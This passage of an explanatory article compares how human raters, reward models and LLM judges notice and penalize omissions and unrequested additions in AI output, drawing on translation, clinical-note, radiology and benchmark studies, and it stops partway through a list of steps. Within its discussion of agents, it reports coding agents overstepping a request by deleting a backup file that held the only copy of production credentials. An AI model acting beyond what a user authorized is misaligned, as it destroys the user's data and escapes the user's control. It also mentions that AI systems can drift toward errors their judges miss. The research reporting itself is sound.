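# Leaving out what was asked and adding what was not: how raters and reward models treat the two errors

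## What counts as an omission, and what counts as an unrequested addition?

An omission is something missing from an AI system's output that the request asked for or a source text required, such as a sentence dropped from a translation. An unrequested addition, or addition for short, is content or an action that the request neither stated nor implied, as when a programming assistant deletes a file nobody mentioned. Developers train many AI systems on the judgments of human raters and other models, so a system can drift toward whichever error its judges miss or tolerate. Researchers have studied both errors in text, images, audio and the work of software agents, and their findings are mixed.

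If R is the set of items requested and D is the set of items delivered, the omissions are the items in R but not in D (R − D), and the additions are the items in D but not in R (D − R). Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of requested items that were delivered (|R ∩ D| / |R|). Precision is the share of delivered items that were requested (|R ∩ D| / |D|). For the prompt "a red bicycle beside a blue bench", R has two members if we count only objects.

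| Image | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and bench | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle, no bench | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Bicycle, bench and a dog | 1 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Bicycle and a chair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The chair in place of the bench is a substitution, which counts as one omission and one addition. The last column gives F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to score sets of correct answers that language models write. F1 penalizes an omission more than an addition, but the gap narrows as lists grow. With two requested objects, one omission lowers the score by a third and one addition lowers it by a fifth. With twenty, the drops are 2.6% and 2.4%.

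All these fractions depend on what counts as an item. If the colors and the position count too, the prompt has five items (bicycle, red, bench, blue, beside), and the image with no bench contains two of them, so its coverage is 2/5. Comparing sets of items also misses errors in order and quality. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), a framework for building videos of step-by-step tasks that go wrong, starts from deletion, insertion and substitution, then adds two categories, one for steps in the wrong order and one for the right step done badly.

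### Where a request ends

In translation, the boundary of R is fairly clear because the source text sets it. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 schemes for marking errors and found almost complete agreement that content errors divide into omission, addition and substitution. Ten of the schemes come from machine translation and the others from summarization or turning data into text. In all of these tasks, the input largely determines what the output should contain. Huidrom and Belz warn that errors are much harder to define when a prompt only guides the output, as in most chatbot requests.

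Requests imply requirements that they do not state. This is true even in translation, where there is a source text to work from. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the widely used translation error scheme Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied, or obligatory". People who write prompts also leave out a good deal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

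Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a developer who builds a travel adviser on a large language model (LLM) and never mentions visas in its instructions. A visa reminder could then count as an addition, but a traveler bound for China may think any competent itinerary includes one and see its absence as an omission. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, stated only half of each task's requirements in any one prompt, and checked whether the models met the rest anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. A requirement entered the list if one of three annotators thought it important, so the 60 items are better read as things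 somebody would want than as things every such request implies.

Changing the boundary of R affects what counts as either error. Expanding R to include the visa reminder means that the reminder is no longer an addition in itineraries that have it, and its absence becomes an omission in those that don't. Two raters can therefore agree on what an output says but disagree about which error it contains.

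Images raise a further difficulty because a picture can hardly leave open details that a sentence can, such as a doctor's sex and clothes. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) count attributes that a model fills in by default as unrequested content, as when it repeatedly draws "a doctor" as a man in a white coat. If every such default counted as an addition, almost no image would reach a precision of 1. It makes more sense to object to a default across a hundred images of doctors than in any single one.

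For agents, meaning systems that act on a computer by running commands and editing files, the useful test of an addition is whether the user allowed it. An agent asked to tidy a folder has to read the folder first, and nobody would call that an addition. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the set of actions that the prompt authorizes "explicitly or implicitly". It counts an action outside that set as overeager if the action changes something or reads a sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys.

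An addition, as defined here, can be good or bad. Some are false. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording or transcript of the consultation, and found physical examinations written into the notes of telephone calls. Some are irrelevant, like the dog beside the bicycle. Others are actions, which can't be true or false but can do damage. Qu and colleagues casually asked four coding agents to clean up a folder of five files, two of them trash, and three of the agents also deleted a backup file holding the only copy of a company's production credentials. Some additions are welcome, as the visa reminder would be to a traveler who had not thought of it. An addition can also be both false and harmful. In one consultation in the scribe audit, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded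 an aspirin allergy, which could keep aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

### The names that different fields use

*Hallucination* is the most common name for an addition and the least dependable. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds content that can't be checked against the source. An intrinsic hallucination is usually a substitution, such as one date in place of another. An extrinsic one is an addition, and the survey notes that it is often true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer usage, in which "intrinsic" means unsupported by the information supplied with the prompt and "extrinsic" means unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. A true sentence that is missing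 from the source is therefore extrinsic in the older usage and intrinsic in the newer one. Huidrom and Belz prefer the word "addition", partly because hallucination is associated with mental illness.

In image captioning, the picture is the source and the text is the output. Researchers measure invented objects with CHAIR, the share of objects mentioned in the caption that are not in the picture, which equals 1 minus precision. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) pairs CHAIR with coverage, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions. In image generation, where the text is the source, Kasaei and Rohban call a missing object "neglect" and an extra one "object hallucination". They treat checks for requested elements as a lower bound on performance and checks for extras as an upper bound.

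Chen and colleagues use "over-inclusion" for one kind of addition, a wrong member in a set of acceptable answers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses "self-initiated overreach" for agents that go beyond the developer's request, for instance by editing code when asked a question about it. *Overreach* is a convenient word for any addition an agent makes by acting. Translators use *undertranslation* for a rendering vaguer than the original, which is a partial omission, and *overtranslation* for one more specific, which is a partial addition.

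*Commission*, the traditional opposite of omission in medicine and psychology, is broader than addition because it covers anything done wrongly, including substitutions. How an auditor classifies substitutions can change the result of an audit. Fox and colleagues sorted 618 verified findings into 207 wrong outputs, 181 additions, 143 omissions, and a remainder of misplaced or unsorted text, so omissions made up 23% of the total. If we treat all 207 wrong outputs as substitutions and count each as one omission and one addition, omissions rise to 350 out of 825, or 42%.

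### How judgments become a score

Most training on preferences begins with comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output has a hidden score r and that the chance of its winning depends on the difference between the two scores. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives:

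P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A is the image with the dog and B is the image with no bench. If A's score is 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time. A 2-point lead gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that an output's raw score has no absolute meaning.

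A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The finished reward model then scores new outputs, and those scores guide the training of the system that produced them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, including that preferences are consistent from pair to pair, that one number captures them, and that it makes no difference which annotator answered. These assumptions often fail in practice. The single number matters most here because a rater's choice doesn't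 record the reason for it, so a choice made by a rater who didn't notice the missing bench has the same effect on the reward model as one made by a rater who noticed and didn't care.

Developers can also replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. To make the grades depend less on overall impression, they often supply a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one at a time. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a version in which the judge scores each criterion 1 or 0 and the grade is the weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights. A rubric for the bicycle prompt might have two equally weighted criteria, "shows a red bicycle" and "shows a blue bench". Both are presence criteria, which an output satisfies by containing something. The image with the dog would get a perfect 1, and the image with no bench and the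 image with the chair would each get 1/2.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics that also give negative weights to undesirable properties. Each of these items is an absence criterion, so an output that avoids the property earns the absolute value of its weight. The total is then divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If the bicycle rubric also included "shows an object nobody requested", with a weight of −1 against +1 for each of the other two items, the dog image would fall to 2/3, the image with no bench would rise to 2/3, and the chair image would fall to 1/3. A blank canvas would also score 1/3, because it shows no unrequested object. The ranking changes because the rubric now lists something that should be absent. One possible explanation for the conflicting evidence on the two errors, then, is that judges penalize omissions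 when someone has listed what should be present and additions when someone has specified what should be absent.

### Frequency, detection and penalty

Studies of the two errors measure three quantities that are easy to confuse. Frequency is how often an error occurs. The detection rate is how often a rater or judge notices an existing error. The penalty is how much a noticed error lowers a response's score or its chance of being preferred.

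An error count depends on how many errors annotators notice as well as how many there are. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had people annotate English-Russian translations from a yearly competition. The competition's own annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. Evaluators recruited for the study marked 3.34 using the same protocol, and professional translators marked 4.66 using a new protocol with no time pressure. This roughly sevenfold increase reflects differences in annotation rather than in the quality of the translations.

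How strictly errors are reviewed affects the count at least as much. Fox and colleagues had one model review 1,295 suspected errors in the scribes' notes twice, and it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their own study and between 54% and 86% in the earlier audits they compare it with. They argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread that large. These percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often scribes leave things out.

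To isolate detection, an experimenter has to plant errors and check whether they are found. Chen and colleagues did this with answer sets, and models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions, which they rarely caught. In a separate set of 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, omissions outnumbered additions among the errors by ten to one, although that count rests on model judgments. The experimenter also has to include clean outputs for comparison, because a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the scribe audit, makes that comparison by pairing each flawed note with a clean counterpart.

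How heavily an error is penalized is a separate matter. MQM scoring conventionally weights a major error five times as heavily as a minor one. The professional translators in the Russian study rated severity from 1 to 5. Per segment, they found 1.56 errors of meaning, with an average severity of 3.89, and 3.00 errors of form, such as grammar and style, with an average severity of 2.74. Errors of meaning were more severe on average, but errors of form had a higher total severity (about 8.2 points per segment against 6.1) because there were nearly twice as many. Errors of meaning here include mistranslations as well as omissions and overtranslations, so the figures don't show whether translators mind omissions or overtranslations more.

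The average penalty a text receives for one type of error is roughly the number of such errors, times the share that raters notice, times the points they deduct for each one they notice. If a summarizer makes four omissions and one addition per text, and raters notice a quarter of the omissions and every addition and deduct two points for each error they notice, then omissions and additions each lower the score by an average of two points per text. An addition therefore lowers the score four times as much as an omission on average, though developers who compare only the totals might conclude that raters treat the two errors alike.

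## Do human raters notice and mind the two errors equally?

Psychologists have found that people often overlook missing information and often blame a harmful failure to act less than an equally harmful act. These tendencies should make raters notice omissions less often and penalize them less. Studies of people checking AI output, hospital reports and translations only partly support this. Physicians and radiologists have caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, but physicians' ratings of AI-drafted notes suggest that they find additions somewhat more dangerous.

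### Overlooking and excusing what is missing

Omission neglect is the tendency to judge from the information at hand as though nothing important were missing. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues studied it in shoppers in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022). In their first experiment, 39 students read an advertisement that listed four features of a pen, such as writing smoothly and not skipping. They said how likely they were to buy the pen, then rated eight features from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), including four that the advertisement had not mentioned, such as non-smear ink.

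Students in a neutral mood rated the unmentioned features 5.1 on average, not far below the 5.8 they gave the advertised ones, and rated their likelihood of buying the pen 5.0 out of 7. Students who had first done a word-association task meant to cheer them up rated the advertised features about as highly, but gave the unmentioned ones 4.3 and their likelihood of buying 3.8. Mantel and colleagues infer that the cheerful students had noticed the missing information and the others had not. In a later experiment in the series, mood had this effect only when the description left out important information. But the pen experiment measures noticing indirectly, because the researchers never asked students what was missing.

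People are less prone to omission neglect if they know the type of product well, have settled on their criteria beforehand, or are cued to look for gaps, according to earlier studies that Mantel and colleagues summarize. Each of these gives a person something like a list of what should be there. A physician checking a note on that morning's consultation can compare it with what they remember, but a crowdworker comparing two essays on an unfamiliar subject probably has no such list.

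Absence is harder to perceive even in very simple displays. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) gives the standard example that people find a Q among Os more easily than an O among Qs. A Q is an O with an extra stroke, so finding the O means noticing that a stroke is absent. To conclude that something is absent, people have to assume they would have seen it if it were there, and they are not very good at judging when that assumption holds. In a pilot experiment, Mazor and colleagues briefly showed people one of the two letters, then asked which it was and how sure they were. People were more confident when they answered Q than when they answered O (a standardized effect size of 0.66, conventionally between medium and large), and their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right (0.73). A rater who judges a summary complete relies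 on the same assumption, though noticing a missing paragraph is a very different task from noticing a missing stroke.

Omission bias concerns blame. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) had people read about a tennis player who wants an opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that a restaurant's house dressing contains an ingredient the opponent is allergic to. In one ending the player recommends the dressing, and in the other the opponent orders it and the player says nothing. The intention and the outcome are the same, but readers often judged the recommendation to be worse than the silence. Because the story states both endings explicitly, readers couldn't overlook the omission, so the difference is entirely in how harshly they judged it.

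It is unclear how far this carries over to grading a text, where the rater isn't judging anyone's character. If it does, an AI scribe that invents an allergy would lose more points than one that leaves out a real allergy, even when both errors put the patient at equal risk.

### Do people catch one error more often?

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before sending. Four drafts contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medication's name, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two errors were omissions. One reply missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

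*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, so 25% to 35% caught it. The number who caught an inaccuracy therefore differs from the number who caught an omission by at most two. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* (PcMED Project) reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician addressed the errors in all four.

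This is weak evidence that people notice omissions and additions equally. None of the four errors was purely an addition. A misspelled drug name or an old guideline replaces a correct one, and the ketoacidosis reply gave advice about stomach viruses where it should have told the parent to seek urgent care. A missed emergency also matters far more than a typo, so similar detection rates could mean that physicians are worse at noticing omissions than equally serious inaccuracies. Finally, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. If many of them were barely checking, they would have missed most errors of any type.

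Radiologists who were looking for errors did much better, again with little difference between types. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 100 hospital reports and asked 12 radiologists to find them. Twelve of the errors were omissions and eight were insertions. Together, the radiologists caught 89 of a possible 144 omissions (62%) and 60 of a possible 96 insertions (63%).

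| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seniors | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 4 attendings | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| 4 residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |

Experience mattered more than the type of error. Only the seniors caught insertions noticeably more often than omissions. The test had only eight insertions, so one unusually easy or hard item could move the result by several points. The article's text gives one resident a lower omission score than its table does, but using the lower score would reduce the overall rate by less than two points.

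The insertions in this study include substitutions, such as "abnormal" in place of "normal". The omissions were also easier to detect than many omissions in AI output would be. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. In Shen and colleagues' example of an omission, the findings describe thickened sinus linings with fluid, while the impression reads "Normal study". The findings show what the impression should cover, so a careful reader can catch the omission by comparing the two. When an item is missing from the whole document, the reader has to know from some other source that it belonged there.

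### Which error do physicians consider worse?

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to report three kinds of error that matter here. An omission was anything missing from the note that the physician would have included. A hallucination was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. An accidental inclusion was something said during the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

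| | Omissions | Hallucinations | Accidental inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes affected | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 33 (9.3%) |
| Rated 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| Rated 2 or 3 | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Share rated 4 or 5 | 10.9% | 22.0% | 15.2% |
| Average severity | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Omissions were the most common error and the mildest on average. Hallucinations were twice as likely as omissions to be rated 4 or 5 for severity, so serious hallucinations outnumbered serious omissions even though there were fewer hallucinations. With only 16 serious errors of both types combined, that difference could easily be chance. The gap in average severity is harder to attribute to chance, although ratings by the same physician are not independent.

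Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score, deducting 0.2 points for each level of severity. On average, an omission lowered a note's score by 0.40 points and a hallucination by 0.53. But omissions were more frequent, so averaged over all 356 notes, they lowered the score slightly more (0.07 points against 0.06). Accidental inclusions lowered it by another 0.04, so the two kinds of addition together lowered it more than omissions did.

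The questions may explain part of the difference in severity. An omission only had to be something the physician would have written down, which lets in many trivial items, whereas a hallucination had to be inaccurate. The worst omissions were as serious as anything the scribe invented. Physicians gave a 4 both to a note that left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication and to one that added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. A note that left out a CT scan the physician had discussed got a 5.

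These physicians were also well placed to notice omissions. They had been at the visit, they typically assessed the note about four hours later, and the survey asked them directly whether anything was missing. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a colleague who reads the note a month later would notice.

Physicians do report omissions without being asked such a question, at least when they can check the source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians wrote free comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. Reviewers counted 46 complaints about missing information, 17 about irrelevant information and 5 about hallucinations or errors. One physician objected that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the source notes. Nobody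 counted the errors that the physicians didn't mention, so the complaints show which errors bothered them but not which they were more likely to miss. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. This is true of LLM judges reading clinical notes, but the study did not test whether it is true of physicians.

### How translators mark and grade the two errors

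Translation researchers have the most detailed rules for grading both errors, and the rules as written penalize them equally. MQM's scoring formula uses an error's severity but not its type, so a major omission and a major addition each carry a five-point penalty.

Omissions are harder to mark than additions, because annotators usually highlight the faulty words in the translation and an omission leaves nothing to highlight. Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simplified version of MQM, has a special marker for missing content. Popov and colleagues instead let annotators highlight the untranslated words in the source text.

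Their own scheme, Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation (RATE), merges addition with overtranslation and keeps omission as a separate class. They reason that readers can see when a phrase remains in the original language, and that a vague rendering still gives them part of the meaning, but that with an omission "they have no chance to identify the lack of information". This is true of readers who have only the translation. The professional translators who tested RATE also had the source text, and they marked 0.17 omissions and 0.09 overtranslations per segment.

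The annotators considered the two errors almost equally severe, with averages of 3.58 out of 5 for omissions and 3.65 for overtranslations, even though their instructions were somewhat stricter about additions. Under those instructions, "adding incorrect or misleading information" was a major or critical error, while minor omissions could be negligible. Annotators were also not supposed to mark an omission that merely avoided a clumsy repetition.

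A larger difference appears in the overall ratings. After marking the errors, the translators rated each segment's accuracy out of 100. Popov and colleagues correlated that rating with the number of errors of each type, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Tau is negative for an error type if segments with more of those errors tended to get lower ratings.

| Error | Errors per segment | Average severity | Correlation with accuracy rating |
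|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 1.16 | 3.99 | −0.62 |
| Undertranslation | 0.14 | 3.58 | −0.21 |
| Overtranslation, including addition | 0.09 | 3.65 | −0.15 |
| Omission | 0.17 | 3.58 | −0.02 |

The number of omissions was almost unrelated to the accuracy rating, although the instructions asked translators to consider whether all the information had come across. Rarity can't explain this, because overtranslations were rarer and had a stronger correlation. Omissions may tend to occur in translations that are otherwise good, for instance where a skilled translator has condensed a passage. The correlations don't adjust for the other errors in a segment, so good work elsewhere could offset the effect of an omission. Alternatively, translators who marked an omission as fairly severe may still have given it little weight in their overall judgment. This second possibility would matter more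 for AI training, because reward models are usually trained on overall judgments without a list of marked errors.

Older research shows that even annotators who have the source text miss errors of this kind. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, built a detector that deletes a phrase from the source and checks whether a translation model then assigns the existing translation a higher probability. If it does, the translation has probably left that phrase out. The detector looks for additions by doing the same in reverse. It raised many false alarms, but it also found errors that all three annotators had overlooked. In the human evaluations that Vamvas and Sennrich cite, omissions were more common than additions, though those counts exclude any errors the annotators missed.

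Automatic translation metrics, several of which are trained on human ratings, did worse on additions than on omissions. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested 24 metrics on pairs of translations in which the worse one either lacked a phrase or had an extra one. On average, the metrics scored the better translation higher in about 86% of the omission pairs and 65% of the addition pairs. Seven of them scored the translation with the extra phrase higher in more than half of the addition pairs. BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, did better on additions than on omissions, so which error a metric handles better depends on how it works. These results show that a metric trained on human ratings can be more tolerant of additions than of omissions, but they don't show what people notice.

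### What a fair comparison would need

Few studies show the same raters planted omissions and planted additions of equal importance. Two errors about the same fact can differ in harm. Leaving a real penicillin allergy out of a clinical note could kill a patient, while inventing one may only rule out a useful drug. Clinicians outside the test would therefore first have to rate how much harm each error could do, so that the experimenter could pair errors that are similarly harmful. The raters would also need some error-free notes, because someone who suspects a gap in every note will catch every omission without telling good notes from bad.

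Some raters should work with a checklist of what the note should contain, and others without one. If the checklist mostly helped raters catch omissions, the similar detection rates among radiologists could be due to the findings section in the reports they read, which already served as a checklist. Comparable tests would be harder to build for images, because raters often disagree about whether an extra object is an error.

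## Why do LLM judges find added text more easily than missing text?

An LLM judge can check added text against the source because the text is in the output. To find missing text, it first has to work out what the output should have contained. In tests with planted errors, language models find additions much more reliably than omissions, but that difference can reverse when a judge lists what the output should contain and checks each item separately.

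### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used a simple test of whether a model can notice an omission. Each model received a document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases used poems, number sequences, and pull requests (proposed changes to software). A short program could solve the task by comparing lines.

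Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, because a model that copied the whole original would have perfect recall. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on pull requests.

For comparison, three of the models also had to list lines from Harry Potter that had been inserted into the poems and pull requests. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. On deletions, they had scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on poems, and between 29.0% and 35.7% on pull requests.

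The choice of text probably explains part of this difference. A line about wizards stands out in a pull request even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas a poem with a line missing may still read smoothly. Otherwise, swapping the two documents turns one task into the other, because a line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original. The model has the same information in both tasks, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how it processes the documents.

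Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) uses to draw on the text in its context. The model computes a query at its current position, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. An inserted line has its own keys, but a deleted line has keys only in the original, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap in the copy.

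To test the attention hypothesis, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. Even with every gap marked, all three models did worse than they had on insertions. A judge can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are.

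Reading order may also matter. These models process text from left to right, so when a model reaches an inserted line in the copy, it can compare that line with the whole original. When it processes the original, it can't yet identify which lines are missing from the copy, because the copy comes later. Showing the copy first would test this explanation.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that consecutive missing lines are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. Trouble with small omissions is a problem for judging, because an otherwise good output may lack only one thing.

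### Have newer models closed the gap?

The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, so later results have to come from elsewhere. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet while testing a format for describing experiments. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On pull requests it scored 44.7% with a prompt that directed it to the changed lines and 23.4% with a more general one.

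The model scored low on pull requests because it listed many lines that were still there, not because it missed deletions. With the general prompt, it found 93% of the missing lines but listed 26 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. With the more specific prompt, it found nearly all of them and listed 13. These results are also not fully comparable with the original scores, because the first attempt went much worse and Benjelloun and colleagues reached these figures only after splitting the work into chunks and rerunning the chunks that failed their checks.

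Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave both tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. Their insertions matched the surrounding document (such as invented clauses in contracts and invented code in pull requests), which largely removes the Harry Potter problem. All three models still found nearly every insertion in pull requests, while their scores on deletions left much more room for improvement. Putting spaces inside words also hurt the models' performance more on deletions than on insertions.

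So models had nearly solved the easier versions of the task by 2025, but a gap remained on harder documents. All four of these models date from that year, and current ones may well do better.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Judges rarely have an original version of the output to compare it with line by line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested a more realistic case, where the judge reads a medical consultation transcript and decides whether a note written from it is sound.

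The researchers needed notes with exactly one known error. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcripts, averaging 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A model extracted the facts from each transcript without seeing the note, three model critics checked the list of facts, and the researchers then used it to repair the clinician's note. In consultations that people had written together with a list of the facts they contained, this kind of extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts.

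Fox and colleagues used the repaired note as the clean version and made a flawed version by removing, adding or altering one fact. Removing facts was hard because 32% of them appeared in more than one place. A panel of models from different families rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, 495 of which were used for evaluation. In 293 of those, the flawed note has an omission. In the other 202, it has what Fox and colleagues call a commission. Of the commissions, 95 are additions and 107 are alterations, which also remove a correct fact because they substitute something else for it.

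They then tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it did this either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

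| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
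| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of the eight designs asked only about faithfulness, so they could be expected to do poorly on omissions. The designs that also asked about completeness are a fairer test, but they did only slightly better on omissions, scoring 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content. The two that flagged many of the notes that had omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies.

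Trivial omissions don't explain the difference. The best design scored only 0.683 on omitted facts graded critical and 0.690 on facts removed without a trace, both below the worst design's score on added or altered content. But more than half of the added or altered category is alterations, so its scores don't show how well judges detect pure additions.

The commission pairs also came from an earlier stage of construction than most of the omission pairs. As an outside check, Fox and colleagues ran the best design on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts whose physician-labeled errors are all substitutions. The design scored 0.827, lower than on their own planted errors but well above its score on omissions. No comparable outside check exists for the omissions.

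### Why better prompts and more votes did not help much

Asking a judge the same question eight times makes its answers less random, but it can't supply a fact that the judge never takes into account. Repeated asking raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Telling the judge to check completeness mostly made it more likely to flag any note. In the single-answer yes/no design, the share flagged rose from 10% to 40% for notes with omissions and from 9% to 32% for clean notes.

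Fox and colleagues also tested three versions of a judge they use in production, whose original prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line slightly reduced discrimination, from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised discrimination to 0.556. The judge detected 25.6% of omissions with this instruction, compared with 13.1% when the line was only deleted. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes. The instruction therefore helped somewhat, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

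Next they tried GEPA, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading about its failures. Rewriting the best judge's prompt this way improved discrimination by 0.004 on consultations not used in the rewriting, far less than the variation between runs.

An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It scored only 0.549 on omissions, no better than many simpler prompts. But all the judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first and in at most 1,024 tokens, so the model had little room to follow the instruction. When Fox and colleagues gave the model more room, the same prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

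### Listing the facts and checking each one

The other method is a pipeline that separates the steps:

1. A model extracts the clinically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
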